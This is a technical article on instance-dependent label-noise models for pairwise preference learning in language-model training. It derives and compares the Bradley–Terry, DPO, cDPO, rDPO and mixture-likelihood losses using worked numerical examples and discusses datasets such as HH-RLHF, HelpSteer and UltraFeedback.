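# Instance-dependent noise models for pairwise preference learning

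## How preference data train a model, and what counts as a wrong label

Pairwise preference learning trains a model on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. A person or another model labels the better response, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, rely on this method because people can usually compare two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one or describe what they want. Some of the labels are wrong. A noise model is a set of assumptions about how often that happens and on which pairs, and a training method can use it to give suspect labels less influence. In the simplest noise models, every pair has the same chance of a wrong label. Instance-dependent noise models let that chance vary between pairs, so a comparison of two long technical answers can be more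 likely to be mislabelled than a comparison of a good answer with gibberish.

Whether the extra freedom helps is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on how "noise" is defined. Researchers use the word for several things, not all of which are errors.

### From a comparison to a training signal

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label that marks one response as preferred. The response marked as preferred is y⁺, and the other is y⁻.

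*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic use of such pairs in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for the response's quality. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

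The link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r(x, y) is the true quality of response y to prompt x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that a response is preferred depends only on the difference between the two qualities, called the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives each response an even chance, a gap of 1 gives the better one about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Nobody observes r, so developers look for the reward model that makes the recorded labels most probable. They do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs, with the reward model's scores in place of r.

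Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual reinforcement-learning objective, which favours high-scoring responses and penalises drift away from a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before preference training. They showed that the best model under that objective reveals the reward it was optimising:

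r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

In this formula π(y|x) is the probability that the optimal model gives to response y, π₀(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same response, β is a positive number that sets how heavily drift costs, and Z(x) is a normalising term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so Z(x) cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. DPO puts the model in training in place of the optimal one, and what remains is the DPO margin, or model margin:

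m = β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(m), where m is the model margin. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has so far raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 4 and lowered that of the other by 6. Then m = 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, the model gives the recorded label a 73% chance, and the loss is 0.31. The margin is positive when the model agrees with the label. It estimates the reward gap but can be far from it.

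Wrong labels do particular damage here because the loss gives more weight to pairs where the model disagrees with the label. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−m), where m is the margin. The weight is about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 0.95, twenty times as much, at a margin of −3. This is sensible on clean data, since the model has most to learn from its mistakes. But when a label is wrong, the loss treats the correct ordering as a mistake, so wrong labels gain influence just when the model has learned enough to order those pairs correctly.

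### Who supplies the labels

Three families of datasets recur in this literature, and they differ in ways that matter for any claim about noise.

HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") is a preference dataset from Anthropic. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with language models and choose between two responses at each turn. Workers chose the more helpful and honest response in ordinary conversations, and the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. The core collection holds 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 adversarial ones, and later rounds added more. Workers also recorded how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest preference rating and otherwise ignored strength, so each remaining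 pair counts equally in training. They did not screen workers for agreement, and a later check found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

The HelpSteer datasets, from the chip company NVIDIA, take the opposite approach and filter out much of the disagreement between annotators. For the 40,476 pairs of the 2025 release, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five judgements per pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three judgements closest to one another, discarded pairs on which those three differed by more than two points, and averaged the three judgements for each remaining pair. The resulting labels have a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but much of that agreement comes from the filtering.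 In the previous release, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878. A method for handling doubtful labels will therefore find fewer of them in HelpSteer than the annotators produced.

All the labels in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, although papers routinely train on it to capture "human preferences". Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, gathered 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores yield 340,025 pairs. Three people also judged 400 comparisons taken from UltraFeedback and three other test sets, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with them 59.7% of the time on average, and they agreed with one another between 55% and 58% of the time, so by this measure GPT-4 is no worse a labeller than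 another human judge would have been. However, Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it, which is a consistent bias unrelated to lapses of attention.

### Three things called noise

The simplest wrong labels come from slips or tampering. An annotator prefers the first response but loses concentration and clicks on the second, or someone tampers with the file afterwards. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models this noise in two stages. The annotator first forms a true preference, and then something external corrupts the record. In such cases there is a correct label, the one the process was meant to yield, and "flip" here means that the dataset holds its reverse.

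Random choice between near-equal responses differs from mislabeling. If two answers are about equally good, an annotator may choose differently on different days without making a mistake. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) formally distinguish the two. In their "mislabeled" datasets, each correct label is reversed with probability ε. In their "uncertain" datasets, the annotator picks a response with probability σ(reward gap / ω), where a larger ω makes choices more random. Uncertain labels are drawn directly from this distribution, so there is no intended label for a later stage of noise to reverse.

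Recent evidence also suggests that annotators are less consistent when two responses are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged the same pairs after three days with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, this 15-point difference could be chance. The scale also allowed ties, so a mismatch was not always a reversal. Still, the direction agrees with *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which examined benchmarks for long written answers. It found that agreement among human annotators fell when the competing systems were close in quality and rose substantially when the comparison included only a strong, a middling and a weak system.

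Annotators may also disagree because their tastes differ in stable ways. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets that had published only the combined labels. Annotators split over which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers excluded pairs where everybody's preference was slight. For example, one prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response spends 356 words on factors to consider and the other takes 53, and people differ in which length they prefer. The researchers attributed more than 75% of disagreements at least partly to factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. They assigned these causes by reading the examples, so the stability of the tastes is an inference. Still, neither vote on the necklace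 responses seems to be an error, and a minority vote counts as wrong only if the developer decides that the majority's taste is the target.

So only the slip is clearly a flipped label, and some other cases are hard to classify. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to reward honesty, yet the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Those labels match the workers' opinions but not the instructions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper concern in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, citing sixty years of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no view. They accept that an annotator who picks the same response in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference, and that training on it is defensible. But a model of random choice cannot distinguish that annotator from one who has no preference, or from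 one whose answers depend on presentation order. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts.

The choice between these readings strongly affects the estimated rate of wrong labels. Agreement on HH-RLHF was 63%, and *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) later had new annotators label preference pairs and found that they matched the original labels 59% of the time. If every pair has one correct answer and each of two labellers errs independently with probability e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Setting that to 0.63 gives e of about 0.25. Im and Li cite work with a similar estimate, which puts the noise in HH-RLHF above 25%. But if near-ties and differences in taste account for the disagreement, the same 63% is compatible with almost no errors.

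### The flip probability

For a given pair, the flip probability is the chance that the recorded label is the reverse of the intended one:

ε(x, y₁, y₂) = P(recorded label ≠ intended label | x, y₁, y₂)

A uniform noise model gives every pair the same flip probability, ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) use this model in *Provably Robust DPO* and require ε to be below one half, since at one half the labels would carry no information. Their theory takes ε as known, and in practice they tune it. Several standard corrections also assume a constant flip probability. Noise is instance-dependent when ε changes with the prompt and the two responses. If half the pairs in a dataset have a flip probability of 0.18 and the other half 0.02, a uniform rate of 0.10 matches the average but is wrong for every pair. Xu and colleagues consider it unfounded to assume that mistakes are unrelated to the content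 being judged, and they are surely right about people.

Labels alone cannot determine ε for each pair. Let p be the Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator prefers y⁺. If the label may be flipped, the probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which is called the mixture likelihood. This equals 0.77 when p = 0.95 and ε = 0.2, but it also equals 0.77 for a pair with no flips and a reward gap of about 1.2 instead of 3. Even a thousand labels on that pair could not separate the two explanations, and most training sets have only one label per pair. A method therefore needs a further assumption about where flips happen, and methods differ mainly in that assumption. The retest figures do not show which explanation is right, because they suggest only that agreement varies from pair to pair, which the Bradley–Terry model predicts even without flips whenever reward gaps vary.

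### How researchers test a correction

Nobody knows which labels in a real dataset are flips, so experimenters often reverse some labels themselves and test how well a method performs. This is called injected noise. Its advantage is that the experimenters know the position of every flip they added. Chowdhury and colleagues did this with film reviews from IMDb and with HH-RLHF. A dataset with injected noise also keeps its natural noise, meaning the errors and ambiguities it had when collected. If a quarter of the labels were already flips and an experimenter reverses a random fifth of the whole dataset, 35% end up wrong rather than 45%, because some of the reversals correct existing flips. In UltraFeedback, the "clean" labels that injection reverses are only GPT-4's opinions. The experimenter also chooses the rule for placing the flips, so a method that assumes the same rule has an advantage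 that it may not have on natural noise.

Preference accuracy, one of the two dominant metrics, is the share of held-out pairs on which the model margin is positive, meaning that the model orders the two responses as the label does. It is exact and easy to compute, but errors in the held-out labels distort it. If a fifth of those labels are flipped, a model that always picks the intended response scores 80%, and a model that has learned to imitate the annotators' predictable mistakes can score higher.

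Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to that of a fixed comparison model, with ties usually counting half. The judge is usually another language model, and the choice of judge affects the result. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and a panel of three people assess the same 266 comparisons, and counted only outright wins. The average win rate was 67.3% with GPT-4 as judge, 76.1% with Claude and 64.3% with the people. On the prompts from one of the three test sets, their model's win rate was 61.0% with GPT-4 and 46.3% with the people. Differences this large are a reason to be cautious about a gain of two or three points from a new loss function, especially when GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and judges the result.

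## The Bradley–Terry model already expects more errors near ties

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator has some chance of preferring the worse response in every pair, and that chance is highest when the two responses are about equally good. Anyone who adds a noise correction therefore needs to know which errors the model already covers.

### Where the sigmoid comes from

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that people compare two things through impressions that vary from one occasion to the next. In his model, applied to preference data, an annotator's impression of a response is its true quality plus a random error, and the annotator picks the response that makes the better impression. Economists call this a random utility model. Thurstone gave the errors a normal distribution. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a different formula, in which each item has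 a positive strength and its probability of winning is proportional to that strength. Their formula also follows from random impressions if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians mostly use for the largest value in a sample.

Write r₁ and r₂ for the two qualities and g₁ and g₂ for independent errors with P(g ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t)). Suppose the first response makes an impression of exactly t. The second makes a weaker one with probability exp(−e^(r₂−t)). Multiplying this by the probability density of the first impression and integrating over all t gives

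P(y₁ preferred) = ∫ e^(r₁−t) exp(−e^(r₁−t)) exp(−e^(r₂−t)) dt

Substituting s = e^(−t) turns this into a standard exponential integral from 0 to infinity:

∫ e^(r₁) exp(−s(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))) ds = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The choice depends only on the difference between the two errors. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves the same result by assuming that this difference has a logistic distribution, as it does when the errors are independent and Gumbel-distributed with equal scale.

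The Bradley–Terry formula does not specify where the randomness comes from. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) assume that each annotator is perfectly consistent but has personal biases, so chance enters only through who judges the pair. They add that the same formula can be derived by putting the randomness in the comparison itself. So even a perfect fit to a dataset would not show whether annotators disagreed because their tastes differed or because their individual judgments were inconsistent.

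### Wrong choices that need no correction

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator chooses the worse of two responses with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the reward gap. This is 50% at a gap of 0, 27% at 1, 12% at 2 and 1.8% at 4. The chance of a wrong choice therefore already varies from pair to pair, but it depends only on the gap. The label still correctly records what the annotator chose, so a wrong choice is not a flip.

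Training copes with them unaided. Suppose annotators prefer y₁ with probability p = σ(d), and let m be the model's estimate of the gap. The expected loss is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(m))

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to m is σ(m) − p, which is zero only when m = d. Annotators' wrong choices make it possible to estimate the gap, since a 27% error rate indicates a gap of 1 rather than 3. If annotators always chose the better response, the loss would keep falling as m grew, and the labels would contain no information about the size of the gap.

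This argument assumes many labels for each pair, which preference datasets rarely have. Sun and colleagues point out that N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, whereas scoring each response separately would take on the order of N log N comparisons, so a reward model has to pool evidence from similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network using fixed numerical representations of the text can recover the true reward gaps as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward is smooth enough and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

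The Bradley–Terry curve alone could produce the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues found on HH-RLHF if the reward gaps followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.35. In that case, 28% of labels would favour the worse response even with no flipped labels. Nobody knows whether the real gaps follow this distribution.

A correction that assumes extra errors near ties may therefore count the same noise twice. For example, annotators choose the better response 73% of the time when the gap is 1. If a method wrongly adds a flip probability of 0.2 because the pair is close, its mixture likelihood matches 73% only when the probability before flips is 0.885, so it estimates a gap of about 2. The method still ranks the responses correctly, but in DPO the doubled gap means that the log-probability ratio between them must move twice as far from its value under the reference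 model.

Giving near-ties a low reliability weight causes a different problem. If the weight ignores which response the annotator chose, it multiplies both terms of the loss equally and leaves the best estimate for that pair at d. But it discounts informative labels. In this model, one label carries p(1 − p) of statistical information about the gap, which is 0.25 at a tie and 0.018 at a gap of 4. A near-tie label is about fourteen times as informative as a label at a gap of 4, even though it is far more likely to favour the worse response.

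Extra errors near ties are still possible. The recording slips that Xu and colleagues model may be more common on close pairs, in which case the correction is right. But disagreement on close pairs is not enough to show such slips, so justifying the correction requires other evidence of them.

### Errors at large gaps and errors from style

The Bradley–Terry curve falls towards zero as the gap grows, and real annotators do not become infallible. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had contractors compare clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, on the grounds that people make some errors however large the difference is. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so the chance of a wrong choice is

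0.05 + 0.9/(1 + e^|d|)

This error rate never falls below 5%. At a gap of 4 it is 6.6%, compared with 1.8% under the plain model. If p is the plain model's error rate, the formula is identical to a uniform flip rate of 5%, because 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.9p + 0.05. Thurstone's normal errors would make the problem worse, because his curve, scaled to match the sigmoid near zero, gives only a 0.6% chance of a wrong choice at a gap of 4.

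An error floor limits how strongly a single label can affect training. Suppose a model scores one response 8 points above another, but the label favours the lower-scored one. The plain loss on that pair is about 8. With the floor that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the loss is about 3, and a larger score gap would barely raise it, because the method always assumes some chance of a careless answer. They list this adjustment among several changes they found helpful in early experiments.

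Length and style cause a different problem because they can change the error rate while the gap stays fixed. Suppose the better response leads by 1, and annotators give the longer response an undeserved bonus of 1.5. They choose wrongly 8% of the time when the better response is longer and 62% of the time when it is shorter, but the Bradley–Terry curve gives 27% in both cases. Lambert mentions length bias among the unexpected difficulties of training on human feedback.

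Such a bias is hard to detect from the labels. If choices follow true quality plus a bonus for length, they fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a reward that includes the bonus. The trained model can match every choice probability in the dataset and still reward length. Better statistical analysis of the same labels will not reveal the mistake, so a developer needs outside information, such as a judgement that length should not count.

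The amount of random error may also vary between responses. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) compares the standard practice of giving every response the same error variance to rating players of chess, Go and poker on a single scale. Variable noise scales relax that assumption. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that learns a whole distribution of ratings for each response, which can have two peaks when annotators disagree. When the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley–Terry loss instead, its benchmark results fell by 1.1% to 2.1%. But this change altered the form of the reward as well as the assumption about noise, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the noise assumption.

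### A constant flip rate distorts the reward scale

Even the simplest flips can produce data that no Bradley–Terry model fits. Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C. A is better than B by 2 and B is better than C by 2, so A is better than C by 4. If someone reverses 10% of the labels at random, the share of labels that favour A over B is 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119, or about 80.5%.

The reward gap corresponding to such a share q is its log-odds, log[q/(1 − q)], the inverse of the sigmoid. The table lists these values beside the gaps that minimizing the ordinary loss would give with unlimited labels, divided equally among the pairs.

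| Pair | True gap | Share of labels for the better response | Log-odds of that share | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 80.5% | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| B and C | 2 | 80.5% | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| A and C | 4 | 88.6% | 2.05 | 2.43 |

If each response had a single reward, the log-odds for A and C would have to be 1.42 + 1.42, or about 2.83. They are 2.05, so no set of three rewards fits. Minimizing the ordinary loss gives reward gaps that are too small to match the log-odds of the neighbouring pairs and too large to match those of A and C. Longer chains would make the contradiction worse, because with 10% flips the log-odds of a pair cannot exceed 2.20, however large its true gap.

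If each response really has one reward, chains can therefore reveal flips that repeated labels on one pair cannot. The direction of the mismatch helps rule out some alternatives. Flips push the log-odds for A and C below the sum of the log-odds for the two steps, whereas Thurstone's normal errors would push them above it. But a mixture of careful and careless annotators also pushes them below the sum. The test also needs many labels on all three pairs.

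### When the majority is right and the model is wrong

Although flips distort the size of a preference, they preserve its direction under fairly mild conditions. Let p be the probability that the intended label favours y₁, and q the probability that the recorded one does. Subtracting one half from both sides of the mixture likelihood, q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so q and p lie on the same side of one half. The proof applies to each pair separately, so ε may differ between pairs as long as it is below one half for each.

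It does require flips to be symmetric, meaning equally likely whichever response the intended label favours. Suppose annotators favour a short answer 60% of the time, and a faulty process reverses 30% of those labels but none of the labels for the long answer. The short answer's recorded share then falls to 42%, so most recorded labels favour the long answer.

Even when flips are symmetric and every majority is right, a model can learn the wrong order, because it does not fit each pair separately. It uses the same features for all of them. Suppose that true quality is 10 times a response's accuracy plus its style score, and that a reward model has to learn those two weights from three kinds of pair:

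- Accuracy pairs differ by 1 in accuracy alone, so the gap is 10.
- Style pairs differ by 1 in style alone, so the gap is 1.
- Mixed pairs set a response that is 0.2 more accurate against one whose style is better by 1. The more accurate response leads by 2 − 1 = 1.

Suppose the dataset contains ten accuracy pairs and ten style pairs for every mixed pair, again with unlimited labels. Without flips, the ordinary loss recovers the weights 10 and 1 exactly. With a uniform flip rate of 10%, the fitted weights are about 2.25 for accuracy and 0.67 for style. Flips shrink large gaps far more than small ones, so the accuracy weight falls by more than three quarters and the style weight by only a third. The model's margin in favour of the better response on the mixed pairs is then 0.2 × 2.25 − 0.67, or −0.22, so the model ranks the worse response higher even though 68% of the recorded labels on those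 pairs are correct.

In the worst case, symmetric flips can leave a trained linear model no better than random guessing. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) cites a 2010 proof by Long and Servedio that such datasets exist for a broad class of convex losses. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) adds that this can happen at any flip rate above zero, even on data that a linear model could classify perfectly without noise, and includes logistic regression among the affected methods. A reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features is a logistic regression on feature differences, so the result applies to it directly, but not to a language model whose features change during training. The proof also depends on specially constructed data, and van Rooyen and colleagues show that a strong penalty on large weights makes most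 standard methods robust to symmetric flips.

DPO can reverse preferences even without flips. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO selects the reward whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, among the rewards the language model can represent, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the model can represent the true reward, DPO finds it. Otherwise the result depends on which pairs are common, and the trained model may order some responses wrongly or even earn a lower average reward than before training. Flips create a similar problem even when the model can represent the true reward, because the flipped choice probabilities may not correspond to any reward. In the example above, a more flexible model could fit the mixed pairs on their own and order them correctly, but it would need many labels on those pairs. With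 one label per pair, a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately would learn the flipped labels too.

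## Corrections that assume one flip rate for every pair

If every pair has the same flip rate ε, a developer who knows ε can correct the loss without knowing which labels are wrong. There are three standard corrections, and an instance-dependent method is worth its extra complexity only if it beats them.

The oldest correction comes from statistics, where in 1988 Copas proposed a simple model of yes-or-no data that allows for a small number of misrecorded answers. For preference pairs, this becomes the mixture likelihood with the same ε for every pair. Eric Mitchell, who co-developed DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note, and Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO (rDPO) in 2024.

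### Three losses and their gradient weights

Let p = σ(m) be the probability that the model in training gives to the recorded label, where m is the model margin. The DPO loss is −log p. The corrected losses are:

- Mixture likelihood: −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]
- cDPO: −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p)
- rDPO: [−(1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε)

The mixture, cDPO and rDPO losses all equal the DPO loss when the flip rate ε is 0. cDPO applies label smoothing by training on each pair as though a share 1 − ε of the votes had gone to the recorded winner and ε to the loser. rDPO subtracts the loss for the reversed label, whereas cDPO adds it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes the mixture as the exact likelihood when the flip rate is ε, cDPO's loss as an upper bound on the mixture's, and rDPO as an unbiased correction.

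The gradient weight measures how strongly one label pushes the margin in its own direction. For DPO it is 1 − p. Chowdhury and colleagues show that cDPO subtracts ε from this weight and that rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to it. For the mixture likelihood, Xu and colleagues derive a weight that multiplies DPO's by a factor depending on p:

(1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε]

The table gives the weights at ε = 0.2.

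| Model's probability for the label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.073 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.007 |

### cDPO limits margins but does not undo flips

The mixture loss takes the logarithm of an average, while cDPO averages two logarithms. Because −log is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

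−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)] ≤ −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p)

The two losses are equal at p = 0.5, and the gap between them grows as p moves away from 0.5 in either direction. At ε = 0.2 and p = 0.1, the mixture loss is 1.35 and cDPO's is 1.86. At p = 0.001, they are 1.61 and 5.53. A strongly contradicted label can therefore still dominate cDPO's loss, whereas the mixture loss never exceeds −log ε, which is 1.61 at ε = 0.2.

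Minimising the upper bound also gives a different answer. Suppose annotators would prefer a response 95% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, so 77% of recorded labels favour it. With unlimited labels, the mixture likelihood and rDPO both recover 95%. DPO fits the recorded 77%. cDPO smooths the 77% again and converges to 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.23, or 66%. The true reward gap is 2.9, DPO estimates 1.2 and cDPO estimates 0.7, so cDPO's correction makes the estimate less accurate than DPO's uncorrected one.

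cDPO also does not correct the ordering mistakes that flips cause in a model with shared features. In the earlier example, the reward model should learn weights of 10 for accuracy and 1 for style from labels with 10% flips. Without a correction, it scores the worse response 0.22 higher on the mixed pairs. With ε correctly set to 0.1, cDPO learns weights of about 1.54 and 0.52 and still scores the worse response 0.21 higher. With unlimited labels, the mixture likelihood and rDPO recover the correct weights of 10 and 1.

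cDPO does limit overconfidence. When a pair has one label and the model is flexible enough to fit it, DPO keeps raising the margin on that label indefinitely, even if the label is flipped. cDPO raises the margin only to log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2, and lowers it if it goes higher.

### The unbiased loss and its price

To see why rDPO is unbiased, let L be the DPO loss for the intended label and L′ the loss for its reverse. With probability 1 − ε the dataset holds the intended label, and the rDPO loss is [(1 − ε)L − εL′]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε it holds the reverse, and L and L′ trade places. In the average over both cases the L′ terms cancel, leaving

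[(1 − ε)² − ε²]L / (1 − 2ε) = L

So for any fixed model, the expected rDPO loss on noisy labels equals the DPO loss on clean ones.

A second way of writing the losses makes their behaviour easier to see. Since log p − log(1 − p) = m,

cDPO loss = −log p + εm

rDPO loss = −log p − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]m

cDPO charges for every unit of margin and rDPO pays for it. The payment adds the same constant to every gradient weight, which reduces the advantage that wrong labels have under DPO. At ε = 0.2, a label to which the model gives probability 0.01 has about four times the rDPO weight of one at 0.99, compared with 99 times under DPO.

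The drawback is that the rDPO loss on a single label has no lower limit. At ε = 0.2 and a margin of 5 towards the intended response, the loss is −1.66 if the recorded label is correct and 6.67 if it is flipped. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average to the clean loss of 0.007, but a pair with one label provides only one of them. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately can therefore lower the rDPO loss indefinitely by raising the margin towards each recorded label, including the flipped ones. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the variance of the loss, before division by 1 − 2ε, is ε(1 − ε)(L − L′)², where (L − L′)² equals the squared margin. They assume bounded model outputs, which keeps the variance finite.

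Under that assumption they also prove a guarantee for a known ε. With n pairs and d parameters, the error in the learned parameters is at most of order

[1/(1 − 2ε)] × √(d/n)

The corresponding bound on lost reward assumes a model with fixed features and a trainable final layer, and training responses that cover those features well. Under these conditions, matching the accuracy of DPO on clean data takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, where ε is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

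The margin grows without bound because of the logistic loss. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the same correction works for IPO, a variant of DPO that uses the squared loss (m − ½)² on the margin m. With this loss, the correction only moves the best margin from 0.5 to 1/[2(1 − 2ε)], or 0.83 at ε = 0.2, even when a pair has only one label.

Their main test with injected noise gave rDPO favourable conditions. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 and reversed each label at random with probability 0.4. After 1,000 steps on 10,000 pairs, the mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on the clean labels also reached 0.99.

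cDPO's result fits the calculation above: with 40% flips and no near-ties, its best margin is 0.08, so it barely moves the model from its starting point. But the same smoothing helped when the researchers trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning. Mean reward was 0.87 with smoothing, 0.78 without any correction and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. They report the spread across generated reviews but not across repeated training runs, so the difference between DPO and cDPO is hard to judge. The experiment does show that a uniform correction can work very well when the flips really are uniform.

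### The mixture likelihood already treats pairs unequally

Even with a single flip rate for the whole dataset, a model's predictions can make some labels more likely to be flips than others. Suppose the flip rate ε is 0.2 and, before accounting for flips, the model gives probability 0.1 that the recorded label is the intended one. The probability that this label was intended and recorded correctly is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that the opposite label was intended and then flipped is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The chance that the recorded label is a flip is therefore 0.18/0.26, or 69%. If the model's probability is 0.9 instead, that chance is only 2.7%.

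The mixture likelihood does this calculation implicitly. Its gradient weight is the updated probability that the label is correct, minus p. For the label the model contradicts, the weight is 0.31 − 0.1 = 0.21, compared with 0.9 in DPO. For the label the model agrees with, it is 0.973 − 0.9 = 0.073, compared with 0.1 in DPO. cDPO uses the same formula without the update, so it subtracts p from 0.8 for every pair.

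At ε = 0.2, the mixture weight peaks when p is one third and falls as the model becomes more certain that the label is wrong. The lower weight limits the effect of flipped labels that the model has learned to identify, but it also slows learning from correct labels that the model gets wrong. Because the loss is not convex, the result can depend on where training starts. DPO normally starts from the reference model, where every margin is 0 and every pair has the same weight.

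Xu and colleagues put a separate flip rate ε for each pair into the mixture likelihood. They contrast the resulting weights, which depend on the model's confidence, with the fixed adjustments of cDPO and rDPO. But most of that contrast remains when ε is the same for every pair. An experiment that compares their method only with cDPO and rDPO changes both the form of the loss and the assumption about flip rates, so a gain could come from either. The fair control is the mixture likelihood with a constant ε, tuned as carefully as the other methods.

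Chowdhury and colleagues write down this likelihood but leave it out of their experiments. They object that it is biased because its expected value on noisy labels differs from the DPO loss on clean ones. The loss is biased in this sense, but with the right ε and unlimited labels, its minimum is still at the true preference probabilities, whereas cDPO's is not.

### When easy and hard pairs flip at different rates

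Suppose every annotator would prefer the better response in every pair, so the true preference probability is always 1. The flip probability is 5% for half the pairs, which are easy, and 35% for the other half, which are hard. A developer who correctly measures the average flip probability sets ε to 0.2.

If a share q of a pair's recorded labels favours the better response, cDPO's target probability for preferring that response is ε + (1 − 2ε)q. rDPO's target is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which reverses the effect of a uniform flip rate ε.

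| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels for the better response | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| DPO's target | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| cDPO's target | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| rDPO's target | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Best probability under the mixture likelihood | 1 | 0.75 |

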